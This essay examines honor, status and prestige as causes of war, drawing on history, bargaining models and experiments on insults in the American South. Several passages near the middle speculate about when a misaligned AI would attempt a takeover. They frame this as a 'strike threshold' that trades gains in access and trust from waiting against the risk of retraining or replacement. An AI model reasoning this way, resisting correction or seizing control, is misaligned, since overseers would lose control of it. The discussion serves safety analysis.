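# Honor, status and prestige as causes of war, and whether an AI could share them

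## What honor, status, prestige and reputation mean as reasons for war

Honor, status, prestige and reputation are related forms of standing that people and governments can lose in the eyes of others. Historians and political scientists have long counted the desire to keep them among the causes of war, along with the desire for security and gain. A government with this motive may fight over something of little material value, or when its own generals think its chances are poor, because its leaders believe that backing down would be worse than losing.

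Leaders have often talked this way. In 1911, when France and Germany were disputing Morocco, the British minister David Lloyd George said in a speech that peace would be an intolerable humiliation if Britain had to surrender its great position to get it. In 1914 the Russian government refused to back down before Germany, although waiting a year or two would almost certainly have improved its chances in a war. Tsar Nicholas II told his subjects that he had to protect Russia's honor, dignity and safety and its position among the great powers. Some Austro-Hungarian leaders in 1914 and some Japanese leaders in 1941 chose war even though they doubted they could win.

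Leaders who cite honor when they go to war at poor odds may care about standing as much as their words suggest. But a government that expects to grow weaker also has a reason to fight at poor odds, and one that wants war on other grounds may find honor the easiest reason to give the public.

### Fear, honor and interest

The oldest classification of motives still in use comes from Thucydides, the fifth-century BC Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. He gave honor, fear and interest as the motives that led Athens to hold on to its empire, as *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) recounts. The paper quotes the historian Donald Kagan, who thought the word "honor" misleads modern readers who take it to mean glory or renown. He argued that honor in the sense of deference, esteem or just due also motivates modern nations.

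A single decision can involve all of these motives. Thucydides judged that the Spartans voted for war mainly because they feared the growth of Athenian power. Spartan envoys had said plainly that Athens could avoid war by lifting a decree that barred the people of Megara from Athenian harbors and the Athenian market. Pericles, the city's leading politician, urged the assembly to refuse. He argued that if the Athenians gave way on this small matter, Sparta would return with a larger demand, while a firm refusal would teach the Spartans to treat them more as equals. He added that obeying an equal who issues commands before trying any legal settlement is slavery, however small the matter. The warning about larger demands concerns security, and the talk of equals and commands concerns rank, but a reader cannot tell from the speech how much each mattered.

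Two thousand years later, Hobbes named three principal causes of quarrel in *Leviathan* that closely match the Greek list. Competition makes men invade for gain. Diffidence, which *Hobbes on Civil Conversation* (Skinner, 2018) defines as a lack of trust, makes them attack for safety. Glory makes them fight for reputation, over trifles such as a word, a smile or a different opinion.

Hobbes also explained how glory leads to violence. Each man expects his companions to value him as highly as he values himself. When someone shows him contempt, and no authority stands over them both, he tries to force others to value him more highly, the offender by harming him and everyone else by the example. Men also take offense at slights to their family, friends, profession and nation. Political scientists now use the term status deficit for the gap Hobbes described between the standing an actor thinks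 it is due and the standing others give it.

### The terms, and who has to believe what

Status is an actor's position in a hierarchy of deference. Dafoe and colleagues stress that it depends on what others do and believe. An actor has high status when those below it give way to its interests and everybody expects them to. Status is also relative, so a change in one actor's status changes at least one other's. Actors usually compare themselves with a few peers. China's leaders, for example, are more likely to measure their country against Russia and the United States than against Belize.

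A reputation is a belief about an actor that others draw from its past conduct. States can have reputations for repaying debts, for ruthlessness or for touchiness about insults. Scholars of war care most about reputation for resolve, the belief that an actor will not back down in a certain class of disputes. Which disputes belong to that class depends on what observers thought was at stake. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands, which both Japan and China claim. Staying out of a fight over the islands would damage America's reputation for resolve if governments in Asia or Europe believe that its promise to defend Japan covers them, but the United States would lose little if nobody believes this.

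The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* distinguishes prestige from quality and reputation. A country has a quality if it really is accomplished, a reputation if the members of its group think it is, and prestige if each member thinks that the others think so. In *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige*, the political scientist Barry O'Neill (2006) argued that prestige gives its holder perceived power in the group, and that it matters most when the holder needs support from actors who would rather join whichever side more of the others are joining. Face, a related idea, consists of beliefs about how far others will defer to an actor.

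To see why these layers matter, suppose a king keeps a foreign ambassador waiting for two hours. Ten other ambassadors hear of it, and each believes that he alone has heard. All ten now think a little less of the man who waited, so he has lost some reputation, which depends on first-order beliefs (what I think of you). But each still supposes that the other nine respect him, so he has kept his prestige, which depends on second-order beliefs (what I think others think of you). Each therefore still has a reason to seek his support and give way to him in small matters.

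Now suppose the king turns his back on him in a full reception room. The ten learn nothing worse about him than they did from the servants, but each has seen the others watching. Each expects the rest to defer less, and an ambassador who would have backed him in a dispute now expects to be alone in doing so. Dafoe and colleagues, drawing on O'Neill, state the general rule that a humiliation does much less damage when witnesses don't know whether anyone else saw it.

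Shared knowledge of this kind forms most easily around an unambiguous event. The Institute for Advanced Study essay uses this point to explain why governments seek prestige through nuclear weapons, moon missions and aircraft carriers more than through literacy or better government. A nuclear test is a definite event, while literacy rises gradually. An ultimatum with a deadline is similarly unambiguous, because a government that complies yields publicly, on a date that every foreign ministry knows.

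Honor is harder to define because it also has an inward side. In 1965 the anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers described it as a person's value in his own eyes and in the eyes of his society (quoted in Uskul, Cross and colleagues, 2024). The philosopher Dan Demetriou, in *Honor*, likewise separates good social standing from being respectable, and his example of the latter is a man whom people reviled for doing the honorable thing. Dafoe and colleagues, following O'Neill, define personal honor as having certain good traits and social honor as the group's belief that one has them. The traits vary between cultures, but they generally include readiness to answer a wrong with force, keeping one's commitments, and caring about being seen as honorable.

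In many cultures, a person can lose honor through cowardice, lying or betrayal, and people who learn of one failing lower their opinion of him in every respect. A leader who thinks this way may therefore fear that backing down over a strip of border will make allies doubt his word on unrelated treaties. If he also sees the loss of standing as undeserved, it is a humiliation. A state can fall in rank without being humiliated if its leaders accept that it has become the weaker party.

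### Standing for its own sake, or for what it brings

An actor can value standing intrinsically, for itself, or instrumentally, for the security, wealth or influence it brings.

Leaders have a clear instrumental reason to care about their state's reputation. Dafoe and colleagues describe conflict as often being a contest of expectations. If one government can convince another that it intends to stand firm, the other does better to back down. A state known for resolve can win such contests without fighting, so its leaders may rationally accept heavy losses in a minor dispute to reduce their losses in later ones. As evidence that people also value status intrinsically, researchers point to the pleasure people take in high status and to experiments, mostly outside politics, in which people sacrifice other important goals for it.

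Leaders often talk about honor and credibility, but their statements rarely show which motive led them to war, because they have reasons not to be fully truthful. A minister who cannot bear to look weak may tell the cabinet that the war is needed for deterrence, and one who wants a province may tell the public that the nation's honor is at stake.

Leaders' motives are also hard to infer from their actions. Russia's mobilization in 1914 ended in disaster, but Dafoe and colleagues point out that a bad outcome does not prove an irrational or intrinsic motive, since a decision has to be judged by the information and options the leaders had. They make the same point about fury and self-destructive revenge. A threat works best when the response is automatic, and a man whom everyone knows to be touchy about his honor can easily convince them that he will retaliate even at a loss to himself. It would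 have been suicidal for the United States to answer a Soviet attack on Europe with nuclear war, but committing to do so beforehand could still have been sensible policy if the commitment prevented the attack. On this view, anger and codes of honor may be how people bind themselves to such commitments.

Scholars disagree about whether fighting for a reputation earns one. Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press each studied past crises and found little sign that officials judged an opponent's credibility by its earlier behavior. If they are right, leaders who fight for a reputation don't gain one, and an intrinsic motive or a mistake becomes a likelier explanation for their decision. Dafoe and colleagues think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because officials seldom write down what everyone in the room already knows, and because leaders who expect to lose a great deal by backing down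 mostly avoid doing so, which leaves the most damaging retreats out of the record. Later opinion has moved toward their view. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of newer books, describes a step toward consensus that reputation matters, but says the field still could not fully explain how observers reach their conclusions.

Dafoe and colleagues conclude that the argument over whether actors value standing intrinsically or instrumentally is largely futile, because the two motives are so intertwined. That seems about right for governments, which deal with the same neighbors for decades and would behave much the same under either motive. The motives lead to different behavior when standing is no longer useful, for instance when nobody is watching, or when an actor is about to become so strong that it no longer needs anyone's deference.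 At that point, only an actor that valued standing for its own sake would still care about it. An AI system on the verge of seizing power would be in roughly that position, so the distinction matters a good deal for AI.

### Acting now or waiting

A preventive war is one that a government starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Such a government faces a closing window, because its chance of success falls while it waits. The Spartan fear of Athens fits this pattern, as does the plea of Sparta's Corinthian allies. In Thucydides's account, the Corinthians told the other allied cities that further waiting could only bring disaster, and they also called it a disgrace for the Peloponnese even to hear the word slavery whispered. Hobbes thought that a man who fears his neighbors has no more reasonable way to secure himself than "anticipation", by which he meant mastering others, by force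 or wiles, until no one is strong enough to endanger him.

A government can have reason to start a war it will probably lose, even if honor plays no part. Suppose it is sure that war will come, and puts its chance of victory at 40 percent this year and 25 percent in three years. It does better to attack now. Poor odds alone are therefore weak evidence that leaders fought for standing. Russia's decision in 1914 is stronger evidence, because its military prospects were improving, which favored delay. Even so, its leaders may have feared that abandoning Serbia would damage credibility they would need later, which is an instrumental concern. An affront affects the decision differently from a declining chance of victory, because it makes peace worth less to leaders if they hold back.

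A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject, could face the same kind of choice. If it were capable of a takeover attempt, which means trying to seize control from humans by force, fraud or sabotage, it would have to decide whether to act at once or wait. Waiting might bring it more trust, wider access to computers and money, or better abilities. Waiting might also give the developers time to discover its goals, retrain it, or replace it with a newer model that has different goals. The AI's strike threshold is the lowest chance of success at which it would prefer attacking now to waiting. A system that expected to be replaced next month might accept a small chance, while one that expected years of growing influence would wait for a much better one.

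On one view, an AI deciding whether to keep submitting to humans or attack them could take its standing into account. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about insult, pride and revenge. A system might learn from this writing to care how others rank it, or at least to act like people who do. Rejection or public belittlement might then make continued submission seem worse to it, and it would attack sooner and with a lower chance of success. Wanting human esteem could also hold it back.

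The opposing position is that humiliation and loss of status would not affect when a misaligned AI acts. The AI would compare its chance of success now with its chance later, and consider what would happen to its goals while it waited. It might protect its reputation for reliability, because a trusted system gets more access, but only as long as the access was useful. If it acted soon after its developers overruled it, it would do so because of what the decision revealed about its prospects, such as a coming shutdown, and not because of the affront.

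The two positions make different predictions about an event that lowers a system's standing without changing its prospects. For example, developers might publicly ridicule a model's work and credit a rival model for it, while leaving the first model's access, goals and expected period of use unchanged. The strike threshold may move if standing matters, but will stay the same if it doesn't. Real cases will seldom separate standing from prospects this clearly, because a developer who overrules a system usually shows both a low opinion of its judgment and the power to stop it.

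## Why disputes over rank are harder to settle than disputes over goods

Two governments that both want a province can divide it, or one can pay the other to drop its claim. Rank is harder to share, because there is only one first place and a state that moves up pushes another down. This makes rank a positional good. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, traces the term to the economist Fred Hirsch, who used it for scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply.

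Standing makes a dispute harder to settle when both sides lose it by compromising, or when each counts harm to its rival as a benefit to itself. The standard model of bargaining before a war shows how much these two conditions matter. The fixed supply of rank doesn't explain much by itself. Land is also in nearly fixed supply, and princes used to buy, sell and partition it. If B gained exactly as much from a step up in rank as A lost from a step down, B could compensate A out of the gain, as a buyer of land does.

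### The bargaining range

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) called the fact that governments fight anyway the central puzzle about war. He argued that an explanation must show why the two sides couldn't reach a settlement they both preferred, not only that one of them expected to gain by fighting.

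In his model, states A and B dispute a good worth 1, such as a strip of territory. A settlement gives A a share x and leaves B the rest. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. Fighting is therefore worth p - cA to A and 1 - p - cB to B, on average. A prefers a settlement to war if its share is above p - cA, and B prefers a settlement to war if A's share is below p + cB. Both sides prefer any share between those limits to war. These shares form the bargaining range, which has a width of cA + cB, the total cost of the war.

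Suppose the two are evenly matched, so that p = 0.5, and each would lose 0.10 to the damage of war. Fighting is then worth 0.40 to each, so both would do better than fighting if A got a share between 0.40 and 0.60. If A were stronger, with p = 0.7, the range would run from 0.60 to 0.80, which is just as wide. This is why IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, says that power in this theory affects who gains more from a settlement, not the probability of war.

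Fearon measures the losses from war relative to the value of the prize, so they are extremely large when the prize is a trifle. If each side would lose twice a disputed reef's value by fighting, either would do better to hand over the whole reef than to fight for it. On material grounds alone, then, the quarrels over a word or a smile that Hobbes described should never turn violent.

Rational governments can still fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war. Each has private information about its army and its willingness to fight, and a reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal. A rising state may also be unable to promise convincingly that it won't demand more once it is stronger. Fearon allowed for a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, and first place looks like one of them. He found this less convincing, because states can pay each other, link the dispute to other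 issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In principle two candidates could have alternated, but nobody proposed this because custom and domestic politics ruled it out. Fearon concluded that obstacles like these usually matter more than the nature of the prize.

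He also assumed that leaders would rather have half of the prize for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. That seems reasonable for territory, but it may be wrong for rank. A leader who cares only about being first may value a shared first place at much less than half of an undisputed one. If undisputed first place is worth 1 to each side, a shared first place 0.35, and war 0.40, both will prefer to fight.

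### A cost of being seen to yield

Fearon's model can be extended to include standing, though this extension is an illustration and not part of his article. Suppose A loses an amount hA by settling, and B loses hB, because people at home and abroad regard the compromise as a retreat. A share of x is then worth x - hA to A, so A will accept no less than p - cA + hA. B will concede at most p + cB - hB. A settlement exists only if hA + hB is at most cA + cB, meaning that the standing the two sides lose by compromising does not exceed their total cost of war.

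In the earlier example, the two states are evenly matched and war costs each 0.10. If hA is 0.15 and hB is 0.10, A needs at least 0.55 of the territory and B needs at least 0.50. Together they need 1.05 of a territory worth 1, so they fight. Each expects 0.40 from the war, less than the 0.50 it would have received from an equal split.

The same arithmetic explains why a government might fight at poor odds. Suppose B offers half and no more. If A doesn't care about standing, it prefers war only when its chance of victory is above 0.60. If A would lose 0.15 in standing by accepting the offer, it prefers war at any chance above 0.45, so the threshold falls by the full value of hA.

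This result depends a good deal on who loses standing and when. If observers think that only A has yielded, B loses no standing and the range runs from 0.55 to 0.60. Both sides are most likely to lose standing when each has told its own public that it will never compromise.

War can also damage a state's standing. If the loser would lose 0.20 in standing and the winner would gain none, each side expects to lose a further 0.10 by fighting, and the range reopens between 0.45 and 0.60. If the winner gains what the loser loses, the two effects cancel for evenly matched states, and they fight after all. Concern for standing therefore leads to war only if leaders expect to lose more of it by giving way than by fighting and perhaps losing. A code of honor that prizes readiness to fight would lead them to expect this.

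A government can gain from this concern. If hA is 0.15 and hB is zero, every possible settlement gives A more than half. A does better as hA rises to 0.20, the total cost of war, but above that no settlement is possible. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017) found a similar trade-off in a fuller model, where actors' preferences about conflict can differ from their material interests and the preferences of materially successful actors spread. "Irrationally" tough actors got better bargains, but also more wasteful conflict.

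The illustration treats hA and hB as given numbers, so it can't explain why people see one gesture as a surrender and another as a courtesy. O'Neill's *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999) examines the symbols themselves, using game theory to analyze honor, face, prestige, insults and apologies.

### Wanting to be ahead of a rival

Some leaders may want to do better than a particular rival, whatever anyone thinks of the settlement. A second illustration models this by subtracting a fraction *a* of the other side's payoff from each side's own. This is Fearon's model when *a* is 0, and when *a* is 1 each side cares only about the gap between their payoffs.

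Suppose a is 0.5 and B offers A a share of 0.42. In Fearon's model A would accept, because war is worth only 0.40. Here A also subtracts half of the 0.58 that B would keep, so it values the offer at 0.13. War would leave each side with 0.40 on average, which A values at 0.20 after the same subtraction. A therefore fights and ends up, on average, with less territory and wealth than B had offered.

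A values a settlement at x - a(1 - x) and a war at (p - cA) - a(1 - p - cB). Setting these equal gives the smallest share A will accept, p - (cA - a·cB)/(1 + a). Similarly, the largest share B will let A have is p + (cB - a·cA)/(1 + a). The range of shares both will accept is therefore (1 - a)/(1 + a) times its old width, cA + cB.

In Fearon's model the range exists because war is costly to both sides. Here each side gets some satisfaction from the other's costs, which offsets part of its own. At a = 0.5 the range shrinks to a third of its width, and A's share has to fall between about 0.47 and 0.53. At a = 1 only one division is left, an equal split if the states are evenly matched and have equal costs. If A then put its chance of winning at 51 percent and B put it at 50, no division would satisfy both.

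*Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) contains the published model closest to this one. In a small population of states, rules for choosing between peace and war spread when they bring more success than other rules, perhaps because governments imitate successful neighbors. Because the population is small, a state can get ahead either by doing well or by making its opponent do badly. With n states, the surviving rule in effect subtracts 1/(n - 1) of the opponent's payoff from the state's own, which is all of the opponent's payoff with two states and a third of it with four.

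In the model, each pair of states faces a division that they can only accept or reject. When the two are equally strong, states that care only about their own payoff accept any share of at least a quarter. States following the evolved rule require at least a third in a population of four, and at least half in a population of two. A stronger state demands more. In a population of four, a state with two-thirds of the fighting strength would accept an equal split if it cared only about its own payoff, because it would need a share of only 0.44. Under the evolved rule it needs about 0.52, so it refuses.

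The range shrinks less in Konrad and Morath's model than in the illustration. With four equally strong states, it falls to two-thirds of its former width, whereas the formula with fixed costs would give one half. It shrinks less because states in the model choose how much to spend on fighting, and rivalry makes them spend more. This makes war more costly and gives both sides more reason to avoid it.

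Konrad and Morath's result also suggests that a government has less to gain from ruining a rival when it compares itself with several peers than when it has only one. If two states out of four fight, both fall behind the two that stayed out. How far this applies to real states depends on whether governments copy successful ones, and Konrad and Morath offer their account as a supplement to other explanations of war.

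### Unclear hierarchies

In Fearon's model, the balance of power shifts the bargaining range without narrowing it. Wohlforth argued in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009) that the balance does affect the risk of war once states care about status. When the great powers are about equally strong, their ranking is uncertain. Several may feel entitled to the same place, which Wohlforth expected to produce more dissatisfaction and more clashes. When one power is far ahead, the others have less to dispute. He therefore expected peace among the great powers while one dominated, and a higher risk of war if others caught up, even if they had little material cause to fight.

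One way to understand his claim is to look at what a state loses by yielding. Dafoe and colleagues point out that observers learn little when a low-ranking state defers to a high-ranking one, because they expected it to, while unexpected deference changes their opinion much more. In a clear hierarchy, then, the weaker state loses little by giving way, and the stronger one seldom has to. Between near-equals, a concession by either side may decide which of them observers treat as the senior power from then on. In that case hA and hB are both large, the condition under which the range disappears.

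But wars between near-equals could have another cause. Konrad and Morath quote the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that nations hesitate to fight without a good chance of winning, and that both sides can believe they have one only when they are about evenly matched. In Fearon's model, overconfidence on both sides can prevent a settlement. If two people dispute $100 and a fight would cost each of them $20, neither will accept less than $80 when both are sure of winning, so they cannot agree on a split. More frequent war between equals would therefore fit Organski's explanation as well as Wohlforth's.

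Some historical evidence also counts against Wohlforth. *Great power management and ambiguous order in nineteenth century international society* (2017) describes a "golden age" in which the great powers managed international order together, at a time when perceptions of who counted as a great power were more fluid than scholars usually assume. Wohlforth's claim is also difficult to test because international status hierarchies are notoriously ambiguous, as Beaumont notes in *The Grammar of Status Competition* (2020). A historian who knows that a war broke out may find it easy to decide that the ranking had been unclear.

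### Reputation as collateral

A government can deliberately make yielding more harmful to itself. It has a reason to say that honor forbids a concession even when this is untrue, so its opponent has a reason to doubt it. A public vow is more convincing because breaking it would hurt the government. Dafoe and colleagues compare this to posting collateral, since the government risks the future benefits of its reputation to make a present commitment believable.

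Suppose that A, in the original example, publicly swears to accept no less than 0.58, and would lose 0.20 in standing by breaking its word. Settling for 0.57 would then leave it with 0.37, less than the 0.40 it expects from war. B can see this, and still prefers conceding 0.58 to fighting. The vow has narrowed the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war from 0.40–0.60 to 0.58–0.60, and A loses nothing by it if B gives in. But if B swears at the same moment that A will never get more than 0.42, and would lose as much standing by backing down, no division will satisfy both, and the two governments will have created a deadlock over a good they could easily have shared.

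Dafoe and colleagues describe several ways to acquire a reputation worth staking. A state can fight hard against every challenge, such as one to its colonies, until others expect it to. It can also acquire a reputation for keeping its word, which they call a signaling reputation, so that a simple statement is enough to commit it. A code of honor puts more at stake, since people who catch a leader breaking his word may also doubt his courage. All of this works only if the future benefits of the reputation outweigh the sacrifices needed to uphold it now, and if backing down would really damage it.

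Governments often seem to stake their standing on a dispute. In *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, Dafoe (2012) cites Snyder and Diesing, who found threats that put prestige, honor or future bargaining reputation at stake in all 16 of the cases they studied. He also quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who called face "one of the few things worth fighting over."

It is often hard to tell whether a government is defending its rank or its strategic interests. On July 24, 1914, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned his colleagues that if Russia failed to protect Serbia, it would become a second-rank power and its prestige in the Balkans would collapse. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019) sets out two readings of this warning. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon thinks Russia's leaders were mostly concerned with status. Jack Levy and William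 Mulligan think they feared for Russia's reputation for resolve, its influence in the Balkans and the balance of power. Levy and Mulligan note that Sazonov's report to the tsar the next day said little about status or honor. Either concern would have given Russia more reason not to yield, but the two call for different remedies.

### How governments can still settle

One remedy is to hide the concession, since a government loses less standing when few people know it yielded. If secrecy cuts what A loses by yielding from 0.15 to 0.05, the deadlock in the first illustration ends and A's share can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.50. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, on condition that the Soviet government kept the promise secret. This protected his standing with the American public and his allies. It couldn't protect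 his reputation with the Soviet leaders, who knew what he had conceded, and the secrecy made them look like the only side that had backed down. Secrecy is therefore more useful to a government worried about its standing with the public and its allies than to one worried about what its opponent will demand next.

Ambiguous public wording can also spare both sides from admitting that they gave way. A government may express regret over a border incident without saying whether its troops were at fault. The other government can then announce that it received an apology, while the first denies having made one. But this leaves unsettled who deferred to whom, and if Wohlforth is right that unclear rankings breed conflict, the quarrel may come back.

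Side payments have a long record in disputes over land. Fearon's examples are the American purchases of Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. But President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it, and the two countries still fought that year. When concern for standing has eliminated the bargaining range, a payment between the two sides can't restore it, because one side loses what the other gains. If A needs 0.55 and B needs 0.50, they are short by 0.05, which a third country could supply. The two sides could also trade on a separate issue that they value differently. For instance, A could give up a fishing right worth 0.02 to itself and 0.08 to B. But taking money to drop a claim of honor may itself look shameful, which would raise hA again.

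States can also avoid competing for the same place. Some forms of status depend on belonging to a group, such as the recognized great powers, and Dafoe and colleagues note that admitting one more member to a large group may barely affect the others. Rivals can also seek status in separate rankings. Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) quotes the abstract of an economics paper that uses a model to predict that markets tend to split the worst positional goods into competing status hierarchies. Something similar may happen among states, since a country can earn high standing for its humanitarian or environmental work without much military power.

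Having several rankings helps only if each side is content with the one in which it does well. If the two sides disagree about which ranking counts, having several makes the order less clear, which Dafoe and colleagues list as one source of conflict. States can also use their position in one ranking to rise in another. Levy and Andrew Greve concluded that in its 1894–95 war with China, Japan fought for position in East Asia mainly to win recognition from the Europeans as a great power.

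A state may care a great deal about its rank and still decide not to go to war over it. Before the First World War, Germany built a fleet to rival Britain's, and Renshon attributes its foreign policy in those years to dissatisfaction with its status. In 1911 and 1912, unable to mount a serious challenge at sea, Germany gave up the naval race without a matching concession from Britain, moved resources back to the army and reached a temporary détente with Britain. Levy argues that even someone who accepts Renshon's account of the motive could conclude that Germany was unwilling to fight for status. He also thinks that the naval race contributed to the war.

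## How an insult creates pressure to fight

Germany resented its rank for years without going to war over it. An insult is harder to tolerate than a low rank because it happens on a particular day, somebody is to blame, and onlookers wait to see how the victim responds.

In April 1827 Hussein, the dey (ruler) of Algiers, argued with the French consul about an old French debt at an official audience. He lost his temper and struck the consul with a fly whisk. The French government demanded an apology and a salute to the French flag. When the dey refused, France blockaded his port, and in 1830 it invaded.

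A quarrel like this usually goes through the same steps. Someone suffers a slight he thinks he didn't deserve, and he knows, or soon learns, that other people saw it. He feels angry or ashamed and looks for a way to regain the witnesses' respect. The process can stop at any point. He may take the remark as a joke or decide that he earned it, and if nobody saw the slight, he can pretend it didn't happen. Even a man who feels deeply wronged will turn to violence only if he thinks nothing milder will repair the damage. In the French case, the insult may have been mostly an excuse, since the unpopular government of Charles X wanted a victory before the elections of 1830.

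### The duel

European and American gentlemen turned these steps into a procedure. A man who thought he had been insulted was supposed to write to the offender and ask for an explanation or an apology, rather than attack on the spot. Each man then chose a second, a friend who negotiated for him. If the seconds failed to agree on a settlement, the two men met to duel, often with pistols, on terms the seconds had arranged.

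The rules required violence because a gentleman who declined a proper challenge could expect his peers to treat him as a coward. Under the Irish dueling code of 1777, which Americans also used, a spoken apology was not enough for a blow. The offender could either hand the other man a cane to use on his back while he begged for pardon, or exchange shots. The code also banned firing into the air, on the grounds that a man who had suffered no offense shouldn't have issued a challenge, and one who had given offense should have apologized before he came.

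The same code also limited violence. It discouraged challenges at night, so that tempers could cool, and it required the seconds to attempt a reconciliation before the meeting. Whoever gave the first offense had to apologize first, even if the reply was worse, which settled a question that many quarrels get stuck on. A wound bad enough to make a man's hand shake ended the duel for that day. A duel also kept the quarrel between two men, whereas a feud would have drawn in their families.

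A duel could restore both men's standing, whoever shot better, because each had shown courage by turning up. In one of the code's examples, a man who has called another a liar may explain the insult away only after they have exchanged a shot. In terms of the bargaining model, the men could then settle without the loss of standing that settling earlier would have brought. Governments have no agreed rule for how much fighting is enough for both sides to stop with honor.

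A man could go through with a duel without being in a rage. In 1804 Aaron Burr, the American vice president, read in a newspaper that Alexander Hamilton had expressed a despicable opinion of him. The two exchanged letters for days before they agreed to duel. Hamilton had lost a son in a duel three years earlier. He wrote that he objected to dueling on moral and religious grounds, but that he could not be useful in future public crises if he defied the public prejudice in its favor. Burr killed him. If Hamilton was sincere, he risked his life to keep a reputation he wanted to use, although a man who couldn't bear to look afraid might have written the same thing.

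### Insults in a corridor

After dueling died out, some of its logic survived in the American South. According to one observer writing in 1934, juries in much of the region well into the twentieth century would not convict a man for killing someone who had insulted him, as long as he had first warned the victim to take the insult back. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues quote this in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996) as evidence of a "culture of honor", in which even small disputes become contests for reputation and status.

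Cohen and colleagues trace the South's code of honor to herding. Many early settlers of the South came from herding country on the fringes of Britain, where a family's wealth was in animals that thieves could drive off and the law was weak or far away. A man known to answer every insult was a less attractive target. States are in a similar position, since they have no police to call. The researchers think the code outlived these conditions in the South because men continued to enforce it on each other. They cite homicide records, in which white men in the South killed more often than white men in the North during arguments, but not during robberies and other felonies.

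To test the idea in a laboratory, researchers ran three experiments at the University of Michigan, with 83, 173 and 148 white male students who had grown up in either the North or the South. Each student had to carry a questionnaire down a narrow corridor. On the way, an accomplice bumped some of the students with his shoulder and called them an "asshole". Students in a control group made the same walk undisturbed.

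In the first experiment, the students then finished a story about a man who keeps making passes at another man's fiancée. In the second, the experimenters measured two hormones in the students' saliva: cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which researchers associate with aggression and dominance. In the third, a man six feet three and 250 pounds strode toward each student down the middle of a corridor where tables left room for only one person. He noted how close the student came before giving way.

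| Measure | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, control | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which they gave way | 37 inches | 108 inches | 59 inches | 75 inches |

Southerners in the control group gave way earliest of all, which fits the region's reputation for politeness. After an insult they came closest.

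Cohen and colleagues also asked the students to guess, on a scale from 1 to 5, how manly and tough another man thought they were. Southerners who had been insulted in front of that man guessed 3.05 on average, while other southerners guessed 3.48. The northerners' averages were 3.34 and 3.47, respectively. The insulted southerners believed they had lost standing with the witness, although the insult did not change how tough the students considered themselves.

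One result that fits the theory badly is that an insult in front of witnesses produced no more aggression than one in an empty corridor. Cohen and colleagues, who had expected more, blame their design because the witnesses were strangers whom the students would never meet again, and they suggest using friends or relatives instead. They may be right, but the experiments give little support to the idea that an audience makes retaliation more likely. A man insulted in private may still retaliate to prove himself to the person who insulted him, or just because he is angry.

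The hormone results are weaker than they look. Cohen and colleagues compared insulted southerners with the three other groups combined, and found a difference that chance would produce less than 3 times in 100. A stricter test is whether the insult raised hormone levels more in southerners than in northerners. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts this difference at about one standard error for each hormone, which chance could easily produce. For the distance in the corridor, it is more than two standard errors. Testosterone also does not reliably show what a man wants. Knight and Mayr write in *Causal Effect of Testosterone on Men's Competitive Behavior* that most studies of testosterone in humans have been correlational and that their findings conflict.

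### Whether the findings hold up

*Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019), a Replication Index critique of how a leading textbook presents this research, says there were no known attempts to repeat the experiments. It notes that the textbook describes southerners as flashing with anger, although the difference in anger was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments. It also criticizes the textbook for omitting several measures on which the insult had no effect, including willingness to take electric shocks and boasts about drinking and fast driving. Cohen and colleagues had reported these null results and concluded that an insult matters only in situations that involve a man's status. The critique objects that they never tested whether the measures that showed an effect differed from those that didn't. This is only partly fair, because they ran such a test on two of the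 stories in the first experiment and found a clear difference.

Later researchers have mostly tested the general idea with other people and other methods. In *A bumpy train ride* (2007), IJzerman, van Dijk and Gallucci had an accomplice bump into and insult half of 42 Dutch male train travelers. Among the insulted men, those who held strongly to honor norms were angrier than the rest, but this comparison involved about 21 people. The review *The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes* reports a similar link between threats to honor and aggression among Turkish and Dutch-Turkish participants.

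Lopez (2024) notes in *Beyond the Dichotomy* that American research has relied almost entirely on sorting whole states into two groups. But southerners may differ from northerners in many ways besides honor. *Adding injury to insult*, a chapter of a Dutch dissertation, addresses this problem by inducing a concern for honor experimentally. Insults then made participants with a strong concern for honor feel threatened.

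Jones (2010), however, concluded in *Culture of honor, psychopathy, and aggression* that there may be limits to the link between honor and aggression. She studied 144 students at Emory University, including women and members of ethnic minorities, and had 81 of them insulted. She did find that honor was related to indirect aggression, such as gossiping and spreading rumors, so people who care about honor may not always hit back openly. Jones also describes an experiment by the psychologist P. J. Henry, in which people of low status were more aggressive if they had not first had a chance to establish their own worth. If that is right, a person who can recover standing in another way has less need to fight.

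The corridor result is therefore promising but still needs a direct replication with more people. The experiment measured how men behaved a few seconds after being insulted in person, which is very different from how a government decides to go to war.

### Anger and humiliation

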